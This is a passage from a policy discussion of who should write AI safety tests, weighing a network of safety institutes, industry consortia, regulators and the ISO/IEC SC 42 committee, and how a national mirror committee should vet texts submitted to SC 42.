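The lack of legitimacy also matters in practice, because companies and governments outside the Network have less reason to accept a test they had no part in writing. China and India are not members, and Kenya is the only African member. Under trade law, an agreement among ten members may not qualify as an international standard. Consortia are open mainly to firms that can pay, and a regulator's code applies only within its jurisdiction.

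Fort doesn't treat the three models as rivals, and suggests that the institutes could submit their standards to SC 42 later. It makes sense to divide the work. Institutes can develop the tests, revise them as models change and keep dangerous questions secret. SC 42 can standardise the parts that should stay the same, such as terms, records and what a report must contain. Regulators can decide who has to test and what level of risk is acceptable, because those are political choices that engineers and companies shouldn't make for everyone.

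The mirror committee has to check each text that an institute or consortium offers to SC 42, even when experts wrote it. If the text arrives nearly finished, the committee should ask who took part, which comments the drafters rejected and whether another laboratory has repeated the results. If the drafters can't answer, the committee can propose the slower, ordinary route, with a working group and a committee draft.
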